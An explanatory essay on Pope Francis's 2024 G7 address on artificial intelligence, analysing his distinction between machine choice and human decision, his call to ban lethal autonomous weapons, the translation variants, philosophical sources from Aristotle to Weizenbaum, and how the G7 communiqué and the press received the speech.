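# Pope Francis's 2024 G7 address on human decisions and the choices of machines

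## The speech, its setting and its place in Catholic teaching

On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the Group of Seven (G7), whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Speaking about artificial intelligence (AI), he told the leaders that a machine can choose among options but only a human being decides, so decisions must stay with people. He also asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. Francis died in April 2025. Church documents and the diplomats of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, have continued to use and rework what he said.

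### The session at Borgo Egnazia

The summit ran from 13 to 15 June 2024 at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia in southern Italy. Italy held the G7 presidency that year, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, invited Francis. In her announcement of 26 April, the Italian government's *G7* (2024), she wrote that many people consider AI the greatest anthropological challenge of the time. She wanted the other leaders to hear about the work the Holy See had begun in 2020 with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that companies and public bodies can sign. Scaramuzzi (2024), writing for La Repubblica, thought the invitation also had political benefits, giving Meloni more weight abroad and Francis a way to voice his alarm to the powerful without going unheard.

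Francis spoke in the "outreach" session, which the G7 opens to guests. In *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (2024), Meloni introduced two keynote speakers: Francis on AI, and then Mohamed Ould Ghazouani, president of Mauritania and chair of the African Union, on what African nations expected. The G7's summary of the meeting (2024) lists as guests Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mauritania, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, with the heads of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the African Development Bank. Adnkronos' *Meloni welcomes Pope Francis to G7 summit* (2024) adds the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. Neither list includes China, the main developer of AI besides the United States. AP's *Pope Francis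 becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024) describes a boisterous room that went quiet when Francis arrived and began greeting the leaders.

### What he read aloud

Francis brought a long and a short version of his speech and opened by saying he would read only the short one. Speakers had limited time, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), and the full five pages went into the official record. The Vatican published both versions, the spoken one as a working transcript, in *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

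Francis read the passage on choosing and deciding aloud but left out the explanation in the middle. He told the leaders that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, that human beings can decide "in their hearts", that decisions must always remain with people, and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In the full text, he also describes a decision as more strategic than a choice and says it calls for a practical evaluation. He mentions the burden of governing and names phronesis, Aristotle's word for the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case. The spoken version replaces this explanation with "for this reason", so the demand that people keep the decision rests directly on their ability to decide in their hearts.

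Francis also made larger cuts. He left out his whole account of how AI works, including an example about programs that help judges decide which prisoners may serve their sentence at home, and the hope that AI might become a "bulwark" against the way of thinking he feared. He also improvised, saying "no innovation is neutral" twice and recommending *Lord of the World*, an early twentieth-century English novel about a future without politics. At one point he said "democratic paradigm" where his script had "technocratic". Retellings soon mixed the spoken and written versions. *Pope to G7*, Tulloch's article for the Holy See's own news service, reports the phronesis sentences and the prisoner example as though Francis had delivered them.

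### The address in outline

The full text, published in English in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), is titled "An exciting and fearsome tool". Francis begins by saying that people have always dealt with the world through things they made, which he calls the "techno-human condition". He rejects the idea, which he associates with the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, that people invent technology to make up for a natural deficiency. He says they invent because they are open to what lies beyond them, which he also sees as the source of their openness to other people and to God. But they can use any tool to do harm, as early humans did when they used flint knives both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other.

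AI differs from the knife, he continues, because a knife does only what the person holding it does. An AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers have built it that way, make choices independently of people to reach its goal. This difference leads him to discuss decisions and to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The English text asks for "proper human control", but the Italian *controllo significativo* is closer to "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use in negotiations about such weapons.

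Much of the argument depends on two technical terms. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result. Francis gives the example of a rule that multiplies X by Y if X is greater than Y, and otherwise divides X by Y. If X is 6 and Y is 2, the result is 12; if X is 2 and Y is 6, it is one third, and nobody has to use judgment in either case. A statistical inference is a conclusion about a new case drawn from patterns in many old ones. A bank's program that refuses everyone below a certain income applies what Francis calls "well-defined criteria". A program that estimates how likely an applicant is to default from the records of thousands of past borrowers makes a statistical inference. Most of what people now call AI works in the second way. A training process adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, without engineers writing down the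 rule.

Francis describes this process as a chain of algebraic operations on categories of data, which improves itself by searching for more data and modifying its own calculations. He concludes that algorithms are "neither objective nor neutral" and that they can examine only what someone has expressed in numbers. The first conclusion follows from his later point that the quality of the answers depends on the data and on how people have structured them, not from the algebra, which is itself neutral. He adds that programmers themselves often struggle to understand how a complex system reached its result.

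His remarks on generative AI, which produces text and images, are the weakest part of the technical account. He says that it searches large stores of data and repackages what it finds in an appealing style, so it should be called "reinforcing" rather than "generative". In fact, a language model normally produces text piece by piece using numbers set during training, and it looks things up only if someone has connected it to a search tool. His concern that students will accept an idea as true because they keep encountering it does not depend on how the models work.

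The third part of the address concerns human dignity. Francis sees a society that finds it increasingly hard to agree on what is good and is losing its sense of what a person is. He describes technology as an "arrangement of power" that lets some people do certain things, stops others from doing different ones, and carries the worldview of those who built it. In his view, an ethical decision takes account of an action's results, the values at stake and the duties that come with those values. He thinks people can find shared principles for settling conflicts even if they may never agree on one worldwide ranking of values.

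This is his case for the Rome Call, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, launched in February 2020. Its principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Signing is voluntary and has no legal force. According to Catholic News Service's *AI* (2024), Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had signed by June 2024, and leaders of major religions were due to follow at a meeting in Hiroshima that July. Francis calls this approach "algor-ethics", meaning the ethical moderation of algorithms. In *Beyond Algorethics*, a study of the systems that recommend videos and products, Machidon (2025) considers it necessary but not enough, because such systems reduce people to what can be measured and put their attention ahead of their well-being. A version of this objection applies to Francis's own argument, because if algorithms can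 handle only what someone has put into numbers, an ethics built into them has to be put into numbers too.

Francis ends with politics. He fears that AI will strengthen what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging every question by efficiency, control and profit. He had discussed the idea at length in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment. He tells the leaders that everyone should use AI well, "but the onus is on politics" to make good use possible. Eight days later, Catholic News Service reported, he asked a conference on AI at the Vatican whether calling such systems "intelligence" was not already a surrender to technocratic power.

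### Earlier papal texts and the pope's advisers

Francis says in a footnote that Paul VI had already noticed this mix of enthusiasm and fear on 19 June 1964, when he received the staff of a centre for automated language analysis at the Aloysianum, a Jesuit college at Gallarate, near Milan. The centre grew out of the work of Roberto Busa, a Jesuit writing a thesis on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. According to Rosetti (2014), Busa needed to study Aquinas's use of small words such as "in", found too many to collect by hand, and went to IBM for help in 1949. The resulting index took thirty years and filled 56 volumes.

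The Church's early response to these machines was warm. Time quoted a blessing of the computers at Gallarate that called them "a modern means of contact between God and man". Rosetti connects the 1964 audience with a more careful pairing of terms, the "mechanical brain" and the "spiritual brain". Ten years later, in a speech published by the Vatican (1974), Paul VI recalled both his admiration for the marvel and a point he had added about the place of the spirit.

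Francis came to artificial intelligence through its effects on people. He was using the term "algor-ethics" by November 2019, in a speech about protecting children online. In March 2023 he addressed the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly Vatican meeting between technologists and Church representatives. He urged caution about letting algorithms judge people using data about their characteristics and past behaviour. He said such data can carry society's prejudices, and that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change. He wanted to leave room for mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people do change. The prison example in the G7 address applies the same idea.

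The address is modelled most closely on Francis's 2024 message for the World Day of Peace, which the Church marks on 1 January. That message was about AI, and six of the eighteen footnotes in the G7 text refer to it. Both texts open with the same verse from Exodus about God giving people skill in every craft. In the message Francis had already written that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, and that the human capacity for moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms. Machidon also highlights its warning against using algorithms to manipulate minds for commercial or political gain. Francis also used the message to call on nations to adopt a binding treaty on AI. Neither version of the G7 address mentions one, although several of the leaders who would have had to negotiate it were present. A second 2024 message, for World Communications Day, dealt with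 faked images and voices. In the Italian text on the Opus Dei website, Francis noted that he had been the subject of such fakes himself.

The adviser named most often is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Catholic News Service described him in June 2024 as an adviser to Francis on AI and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on the subject. He was also close to the host government. According to a La Stampa article that IHU (2024) carried in Portuguese, he was appointed that January to lead an Italian government commission on AI and information. Machidon credits Benanti with introducing the concept of algorethics, but Francis calls the term his own in the address. Popes often work from drafts by others, but the Vatican named no drafter for this speech.

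### How much authority the address carries

Papal texts carry different weight for Catholics. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe respect to a pope's ordinary teaching even when he is not solemnly defining a doctrine. The council said they should judge how firmly he means something by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he words it.

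An encyclical has high teaching authority. It is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church and often addresses people outside it. *Laudato si'* is one, and so is *Fratelli tutti* (2020), from which Francis took much of what he told the G7 about politics. A doctrinal note comes from the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, sometimes jointly with another department, and the pope approves it. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence, is a doctrinal note. It explains and applies Church teaching with official authority, but less than that of an encyclical. An address to a particular audience normally ranks below both, and none of these documents binds a government.

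Much of the G7 address draws its authority from Francis's earlier encyclicals and messages, which he quoted or summarised. But he attached no footnote to the sentences on choosing and deciding and cited no earlier document for them, so by the Council's test their standing in Catholic teaching depends largely on whether later texts repeat them.

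## Francis's argument that machines choose but people decide

Francis makes this argument in ten sentences, between his comparison of AI with a knife and his call to ban autonomous weapons. He gives reasons for some steps, only asserts others, and never states one that the argument needs.

### The argument step by step

Francis starts by distinguishing AI from the knife because AI can make choices "independent of the person", in the Vatican's English text. This is the only one of the ten sentences with a footnote, which cites his own 2024 message for the World Day of Peace. The description is reasonable, since a navigation app can send a driver down a street that no engineer picked for her. Francis left the sentence out when he spoke, so the leaders heard only a weaker remark from a few lines later, that machines "seem to know how to choose independently".

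Francis then calls this kind of choice technical, because it comes from fixed criteria or statistical inference. This definition leaves open how good the choice is, since the app's route may be better than any the driver would have found. He explains later why he thinks such choices fall short, in the part of the written text that he did not read aloud. There he says that algorithms handle only numbers, and that AI cannot propose general principles or allow for the human capacity to surprise.

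Francis writes that people "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding". He offers no argument for this and seems to expect his listeners to recognise it in themselves. The next three sentences, on practical evaluation, governing and phronesis, describe what deciding well requires of a person. They do not show that a machine cannot meet the requirement, and Francis never explicitly says that a machine cannot decide. He only implies it with the "however" that joins the sentence about people to the one about machines. Anyone who believes that machines do more than make technical choices will attack the argument here.

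Francis also demands that decisions always stay with people, which seems odd if only people can decide. The most sensible reading is that the demand is a rule for people, forbidding them to let a machine's choice replace a decision. People cannot hand over their ability to decide, but they can treat a program's output as final, and then nobody has decided anything. Francis's prison example supports this reading, because he says the program can, in practice, end up with "the last word" on someone's future.

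He adds that the rule holds even when a decision is dramatic and urgent. This matters because urgency is the usual excuse for letting a machine decide. The Vatican's English translation has decision-making "left to" the human person, which suggests that someone grants it. The Italian verb is *rimanere*, to remain, and the Italian news agency ANSA kept that meaning in *Pope says without decisions condemned to a hopeless future* (2024): "it must always remain for the human being to decide".

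Francis also argues that taking away people's ability to decide "about themselves and their lives" would condemn humanity to a future without hope. He does not explain the link, but his speech to the Minerva Dialogues the year before suggests one. Forecasting from past records means treating a life as more or less settled, whereas a person who decides can treat it as still open. That is a decent argument, but for a narrower conclusion than his, because it concerns people's decisions about their own lives, and only a few lines earlier he was talking about rulers who decide for others. A woman has no more say over her own life when a minister settles her case than when a program does. She can plead with the minister and perhaps help vote the minister out, which is worth a good deal, but it is a different benefit and Francis does not mention it.

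Francis ends his argument with human dignity. In the English text, dignity "depends on" human control over machines' choices. The Italian idiom, *ne va della stessa dignità umana*, means that dignity itself is at stake, and the German translators conveyed that meaning. The difference matters to Catholics because *Dignitas infinita* teaches that nobody can lose their dignity in any circumstances. The Vatican's doctrinal office issued that declaration two months before the summit, and Francis cites it later in the address. If people always have dignity, control over software cannot be what gives it to them, though it can be part of how others respect it.

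In its strongest form, the argument holds even if machines are intelligent. Some matters require a person to judge what is worth doing in the particular case and to take responsibility for that judgment. A program's output provides neither the judgment nor the responsibility, however accurate it is. Treating the output as final makes the matter look settled when nobody has judged it, and leaves the people affected with no one to appeal to. People must therefore keep the decision, and enough control over the machine for the decision to be a real one. Francis supports the point about responsibility earlier in the address, where he says that to speak of technology is to speak of human freedom and responsibility.

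### A mayor and three clinics

Suppose a mayor must close one of three clinics and buys a program to rank them. The program gives each clinic a savings score from 0 to 100, based on how much money closing it would save. It also gives each a harm score, based on how many patients would stop seeing a doctor, which it predicts from records of closures in other towns. It multiplies each score by a weight, subtracts harm from savings, and ranks the clinic with the highest result first for closure.

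| Clinic | Saving | Harm | Result with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Result with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 80 | 60 | 10 | 38 |
| Hill | 50 | 20 | 15 | 29 |
| Station | 40 | 30 | 5 | 19 |

With equal weights the program picks the Hill clinic. If saving counts for 0.7 and harm for 0.3, it picks the Harbour clinic.

Everything the program does here is choice in Francis's sense. It estimates the harm score by statistical inference and ranks the clinics by a weighted sum, which is a well-defined criterion. But somebody has to set the weights, because the mayor can't work out from records of past closures how much money a missed appointment is worth. Somebody also has to decide whether to close a clinic at all, since the town could instead shorten the hours at all three. And the mayor may know things the program has no column for. For example, the bus from the harbour might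 stop running in the spring, or the nurse at the Hill clinic might be the only one in town whom a group of refugees trust. Weighing all this is the practical evaluation Francis has in mind. After that, the mayor still has to give the order and defend it at a public meeting.

The mayor can keep the power to decide and still not make the decision. If the supplier set the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and the mayor signs the list without asking about them, then a programmer in another city who had never heard of the Harbour clinic decided how to weigh money against missed care.

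A harder case is a council that does not trust itself to choose which clinic to close, because every councillor wants to save the one in his own district. The council debates in public the weights a program will use to rank the clinics, agrees on them, and commits in advance to closing whichever clinic the program ranks first for closure. It has made an evaluation and will answer for the result. Whether it has decided which clinic to close, or only decided to let a program choose, depends on what Francis means by a decision.

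### "More strategic" than what?

Francis calls a decision "strategic", but the official Italian and English texts differ on how it relates to a choice. The Italian, which the Vatican bulletin marks as the original, describes a decision as *maggiormente strategico di una scelta* (Holy See, 2024). *Di* often means "of", but after a comparative it normally means "than", which would make a decision "more strategic than a choice". The English translators took it as "of" and wrote "a more strategic element of a choice".

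"Than" is almost certainly right, because the English sentence never states what a decision is more strategic than, and Francis has just distinguished deciding from choosing. The French translators in the Vatican's bulletin wrote *plus stratégique qu'un choix*, more strategic than a choice, and the Polish version from the Holy See (2024) makes the same comparison. The Spanish version from the Holy See Press Office (2024) uses "of", like the English, but goes further by making the decision the most strategic element of a choice, as does the Portuguese from the Holy See Press Office (2024). The German translators instead wrote that one could call a decision strategic rather than a selection.

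In the English text, a decision is an element of a choice, so every complete choice includes a decision. A program would therefore have to decide in order to really choose among the clinics. But Francis has just said that machines make choices, so the English sentence undoes the distinction in the sentence before it. In the Italian, choosing and deciding are separate acts, and a machine can choose without deciding.

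The Italian wording still has problems. "More strategic" is a matter of degree, but a rule that decisions must always stay with people needs a clear boundary. A program that plans a whole health budget does something more strategic than one that ranks three clinics, yet Francis would hardly say that the budget program has begun to decide. The word "strategic" also suggests policy. By that standard, the council made its decision when it fixed the weights, and could in good conscience leave the rest to the program. But phronesis, which Francis brings in two sentences later, concerns the particular case.

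### Aristotle, the heart and Aquinas

Francis names no philosopher in the passage, but his use of the term *phronesis* in a speech about governing borrows from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes choice from other voluntary acts. He says that children, animals and people acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily but do not choose. He defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". W. D. Ross translated Aristotle's Greek word, *prohairesis*, as "choice", while Terence Irwin, in another widely used version, translated it as "decision". Francis's "decision" is much closer in meaning to *prohairesis* than Francis's "choice" is.

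Aristotle's account of how people deliberate fits Francis's argument less well. Aristotle says that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes healing as given, and a statesman takes law and order as given. They look for the means, and if there are several, they ask which would reach the end most easily and best. They work backwards, like a geometer analysing a figure, until they arrive at something they can do now. This is close to what the ranking program does. If deciding were only a search for the best means to a given end, the mayor would be doing the same thing as the program, only more slowly.

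Aristotle adds desire and character. He holds that choice cannot exist without "a moral state", because good action takes both thinking truly and wanting the right thing. Having a harm score, a number that stands for missed appointments, is different from wanting sick people to see a doctor. Practical wisdom builds on this and is the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general, whereas a trainer deliberates only about strength. Aristotle's example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, and he credits people who run households or states well with the same quality. This is very likely why Francis turns to "the difficult task of governing" just before he mentions practical wisdom.

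Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from technical skill by comparing deliberate and unintended mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better at a craft than someone who cannot help it, but worse in practical wisdom. A programmer who deliberately makes the software misrank the clinics shows that she knows how it works, whereas a mayor who knowingly closes the wrong clinic shows that he lacks the practical wisdom his office needs.

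People can still get help with their decisions. Aristotle writes that we consult others on important questions because we distrust our own ability to decide, and a mayor could fairly consult the program in the same way. But unlike a human adviser, the program has no reputation or job to lose if it gives bad advice.

In everyday Italian, *in cuor suo* ("in his heart") means little more than "inwardly" or "deep down", and some of those in the room may have heard only that. The heart has a stronger sense in the Hebrew Bible, where people think and resolve with it as well as feel. When Solomon becomes king, he asks God for an understanding heart so that he can govern the people and tell good from evil, a request that links heart, wisdom and government as Francis's paragraph does. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, the official summary of its teaching, calls the heart "the place of decision".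 Francis cites neither text, but they make it unlikely that he was setting feeling against reason. The biblical heart also applies to technical work, which fits his argument less well. He opens the address with a verse from Exodus about skilled craftsmen, and the Hebrew of that chapter describes such people as wise of heart.

Thomas Aquinas, who brought together the Greek and biblical traditions in Catholic thought, uses "choice" and "decision" in a way that conflicts with Francis's usage. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice*, an English translation of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, people first reach a conclusion by reason, which he calls a "decision" or "judgment", and then commit themselves through choice, an act of the will.

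Aquinas also argues that animals do not choose, though he presents a good case that they do. A sheep eats one grass and refuses another. A hound chasing a stag reaches a place where the road divides in three, sniffs at two of the ways, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas answers that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one thing, so the animal moves towards that thing when it appears, much as fire rises. A human being can find something lacking in any particular good and so can turn towards it or away. He attributes the cleverness we notice in animals to the one who ordered their nature, and compares it to the flight of an arrow, which shows the archer's reason, and to "the movements of clocks and all engines put together by the art of man".

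Francis therefore says that machines "choose", a word Aquinas refused to apply to dogs. This lets him describe a program as everyone sees it, picking one option out of many, without arguing over whether it "really" picks. But once he says that AI makes choices independently of the person, he can't trace responsibility straight back to the maker, as Aquinas could with a clock. He needs another way to find somebody responsible, and his demand that a person always decide provides one. His German translators were more cautious. For what machines do, they mostly used *Auswahl*, which means a selection, such as a shop's range of shoes. They switched to *Wahl*, the ordinary word for a human choice, where Francis speaks of people depending on machines and of machines taking life.

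Aquinas calls phronesis prudence, and his treatment of it in New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself* fits the clinics better than anything he says about choice. A prudent person takes counsel, judges what he has found, and commands, which means putting the judgment into action. Command is the chief of these three acts. The program can help with counsel, and its list at least resembles a judgment, but closing a clinic takes a command. Aquinas reserves prudence for matters with no fixed way of reaching the end. Where fixed rules are enough, he speaks of art, which for him covers any skill, even making syllogisms. He also separates prudence from cleverness, since a robber can be very good at finding means to his ends. A program that would rank the clinics as readily for a corrupt mayor as for an honest one has cleverness at most.

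He also says that a prudent person must know both the general principles and the single cases, because every action is a single case. That counts against the council that bound itself in advance. It exercised prudence about clinics in general when it fixed the weights, but when the program names the Harbour clinic, somebody still has to ask whether the rule was meant for a closure like this one, given that the bus service is about to end. The council had finished its work if we go by the word "strategic", but not if Francis means phronesis and "practical evaluation" seriously. Those terms are much better evidence of what he had in mind than "strategic", which he introduces with "what we might call".

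### Weizenbaum and the same line with the words reversed

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a very similar distinction in 1976. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation, and he was shaken when colleagues confided in it and psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes his book as arguing that deciding is a computation, which people can program, while choosing comes from judgment and is what makes us human. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program decides which clinic heads the list and the mayor chooses.

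Francis does not mention him. The reversal shows that the two words establish little without a description of what the person does. Even the summary uses them inconsistently. It says that we should never let computers make important decisions, then explains that deciding is the part that can be programmed.

The two men also argue differently. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay that uses the history of ELIZA to understand ChatGPT, connects Weizenbaum's book with the claim that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. Weizenbaum did believe this. In passages quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he says that people know some things only because they have human bodies, and others only because human beings have treated them as human beings. But that belief was not his basis for limiting what computers should do. He accepted an autopilot that holds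 an aircraft on course, but objected to a computer that would interview people at a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, although he granted that engineers could build one. However intelligent machines become, he wrote, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans".

That makes his position easier to defend than Francis's in one respect. Francis ties his rule to something people are "capable of", so each new machine ability challenges it. Weizenbaum's rule concerns what people should keep for themselves whatever machines can do, and Francis's lines on hope and dignity are compatible with it. But Weizenbaum then has to say which tasks are off limits. He names those that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which is clear enough for psychotherapy but little help with the clinics, because adding up the savings is a fit job for a machine, while the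 town also owes its patients some understanding.

### Whether the three demands agree

Francis asks that decisions stay with people, that people have control over the choices machines make, and that no machine ever choose to take a human life. He treats these requests as one, but a town or an army could meet one and fail another.

Keeping decisions and keeping control are compatible, and both are needed. A mayor who receives a list with no explanation can accept or reject it, so he keeps the decision in form, but he has hardly any control over how the program produced the list. The council that set the weights and then stood back had control but gave up the decision about the particular clinic. In the Italian text, Francis asks for meaningful control over the *processo di scelta*, the process of choosing, which is more exacting than the English "the choices made by artificial intelligence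 programs". A veto over the finished list gives the mayor control over a choice, but control over the process would also let him see the weights, question the harm prediction and run the ranking again.

Shortly afterwards, Francis writes that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control" of either its users or its programmers, and he expects this to get worse as programs begin to communicate with each other. He cut the paragraph containing this statement from the spoken version. The statement complicates his call for a protected "space" for control but does not contradict it, because he never asks for complete control. But he does not say how large the space has to be, which is difficult to settle for systems that their own programmers struggle to understand.

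The sentence on killing is stricter than the rest. Elsewhere Francis lets machines choose, provided that people control the choosing and keep the decision, but he does not let a machine choose to kill. An officer might order an autonomous weapon to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley within the next hour and leave it to find them. The officer has made a decision that one could fairly call strategic, and he has some control because he can call the weapon back. Yet the weapon has picked which crews die, and Francis forbids that. If the weapon only proposes targets and the officer really examines each one before approving it, the machine has made a technical choice and the officer has decided whether to kill. That arrangement meets all three demands.

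So the demands do not contradict each other, but the last does not follow from the argument, which shows at most that no machine should decide to kill. Francis moves to the stricter rule, that no machine should even choose to kill, with the words "precisely in this regard, allow me to insist". He gives no reason for the extra strictness, though one is easy to supply. A weapon that picks a target and fires leaves no time in between for a person to decide, and nobody can undo a death. In the clinic case, the mayor can review the program's choice before anyone loses a doctor, and a later council can reopen the clinic.

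Another possibility is that Francis was using "choose" loosely. In the Italian, no machine should choose *se togliere la vita* ("whether to take a life"), and choosing whether to do something is close to deciding it. The Italian is also broader than the English because it covers a machine that chooses to spare someone. The Arabic translators removed the inconsistency with the rest of the address by writing that nobody may leave the decision to end a human life to a machine.

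Another difference is harder to explain as a matter of style. In the English text, Francis says it is urgent to reconsider autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". The Italian text has no equivalent of "ultimately". There, he says it is urgent to rethink these weapons in order to ban their use, starting now with a practical commitment to more and more meaningful human control. The French and German versions match the Italian. Francis sets human control as the standard for a ranking program, but he treats it as the first step towards a ban for a weapon that selects and kills on its own.

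## How governments, the press and commentators received the speech

The G7 leaders thanked Francis warmly but did not take up the ban he had asked for. The only sentence in their joint statement from the summit that comes close to his rule about decisions concerns judges. Reporters mostly wrote about weapons or about the duty of governments to act, and few explained the difference between choosing and deciding. Commentators disagreed about the speech's purpose.

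### The Apulia communiqué

The G7 leaders wrote in the preamble to their communiqué that they were grateful for the pope's presence "and for his contribution", without mentioning what he had said. The communiqué, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, has a long section on AI, science and technology. Officials negotiate most of a communiqué before the leaders arrive, so the speech may not have influenced passages that resemble it.

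The leaders came closest to Francis's position in a paragraph on courts, where they wrote that AI systems "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges" or with judicial independence. This is firmer than most of the communiqué, in which they usually promise to work towards something or encourage it. It also covers the people in Francis's prison example, which he left out when he spoke. But the wording is weaker protection against judges who keep the power to decide and sign whatever a program recommends. For the rest of government, the leaders welcomed a toolkit to help public bodies improve their services with AI while protecting rights, but did not say that officials should keep the decisions.

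In the Italian government's April announcement, Meloni set the goal of making AI "both human-centred and human-controlled", but the G7 leaders' pledge of a "human-centered" digital transformation left out "human-controlled". Their practical commitments concerned the companies that build AI. The year before, under a programme called the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The leaders now looked forward to testing a way for developers to report on how they follow the code, and promised a "brand" to identify those that take part. That label would not show a mayor how a supplier's program weighs money against missed care, though he might sensibly prefer a supplier that has it.

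The leaders did not accept Francis's demand that no machine ever choose to take a human life. They recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse two non-binding declarations. They wanted military AI to be responsible and to comply with international law, but their paragraph on it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires human control. An autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war could meet the paragraph's terms even though Francis's demand would rule it out.

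Nicole Winfield and Kelvin Chan wrote in the Associated Press article *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* that the final statement "largely reflected his concerns". That is fair to the statement's general tone and its sentence on judges, but it overstates how far the statement reflected his concerns about weapons. They also reported that the leaders had acknowledged the effects of "algorithms predicting recidivism", but the paragraph on courts refers only to AI in "the justice sector". Where Francis and the leaders did agree, Winfield and Chan wrote that he was "in some ways preaching to the converted". Japan had already launched the Hiroshima process, the European Union had its AI Act, and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safeguards.

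John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that the last summit where this kind of star power led to action was Gleneagles in 2005, where the leaders cancelled $40 billion of debt owed by 18 of the poorest countries. But over a million people had turned out for the Live 8 concert beforehand, and the leaders in Puglia faced no similar pressure.

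Italy also had the more modest aim of promoting the Rome Call and winning new signatories, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who was quoted before the summit in OPB's *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest* (2024). When the leaders listed the work they would build on, they named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the recent AI summit in Seoul, but not the Rome Call. Kirton's team, which checks whether members keep their summit promises, reported its results in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). The AI pledge it scored concerned inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. The team judged that Canada had complied fully and France partly, but neither score measures compliance with Francis's three demands.

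### What the leaders said in public

In April, Meloni had expected Francis to make a "decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI. When she introduced him at the session, she promised only "his point of view". Barone and Gagliardi (2024) reported in *The Pope at the G7*, for the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, that she told him afterwards that his words were "clearly an inspiration to each of us" and thanked him for staying to hear the other speeches. She then asked the press to leave, so any discussion of the speech among the leaders after that was private.

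At her closing press conference, Meloni said she would be "eternally grateful" to the pope for a historic moment, according to Il Sussidiario's *G7, Meloni*. She also answered questions about abortion, a controversy at the summit that she dismissed as completely artificial.

*Pope holds private talks with world leaders at G7 summit* (Glatz, 2024) collects what other leaders posted about their private meetings with Francis. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thanked him for his help in returning children abducted by Russia. Justin Trudeau of Canada raised the return of Indigenous belongings held by the Vatican. Emmanuel Macron of France wrote about solidarity and peace. All three had met him before the speech, so they could hardly have commented on it.

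Narendra Modi of India, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and William Ruto of Kenya met the pope afterwards. They did not mention AI either, and none of them publicly took a position on whether machines should make decisions. Modi invited him to India, Lula wrote about hunger and inequality, and Ruto wrote about the wars in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The meetings lasted ten to fifteen minutes and each government had its own business to raise, so their silence on AI is weak evidence of indifference.

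### What reporters led with

Many of the first reports led with weapons. AFP's *Pope Francis urges ban on lethal AI weapons in historic G7 speech* opened with his call for a ban, as did Rome Reports' *Pope denounces use of lethal autonomous weapons*, which noted that United States law does not prohibit such weapons. heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, from the German technology press, also focused on weapons and added that Francis thought little of chatbots. ANSA's short report *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) covered only weapons.

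ANSA's headline omits the word "choose" from Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a life. Without that word, he seems to condemn missiles as well as autonomous weapons, even though the person who fires a missile chooses its target. Barone and Gagliardi's headline also omits it, but both reports quote his full sentence further down.

Winfield and Chan opened with human dignity and the danger of turning human relations into "mere algorithms". Euronews (2024) began in almost the same words and followed immediately with the Pope's sentence on leaving decisions to people.

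Church newspapers and agencies tended to lead with politics. Catholic News Service began with the responsibility of political leaders, while The Tablet's *Pope Francis calls for urgent political action over AI* (2024) and Church Times' *Control power of AI, Pope urges G7* (2024) began with the need for urgent political action. For the Vatican's news service, Tulloch chose the headline "neither objective nor neutral", a phrase from the part of the speech that Francis did not read aloud.

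Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding got much less attention. The Associated Press, Catholic News Service, Rome Reports and Il Sole 24 Ore all quoted his warning about a future without hope, but none included the sentences in which he defines a machine's technical choice and says that humans can do more than choose. Without those sentences, his demand sounds like general advice to be careful with computers. Church Times reported him as saying that AI could make its own "choices and decisions", which removes the distinction.

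Tulloch explained Francis's rule under its own heading, but wrote that "important decisions" must stay with people. Francis put no such limit on the rule. Adding "important" makes it more workable, since few people would mind a program deciding when to switch on the street lights, but it also requires someone to judge which decisions are important.

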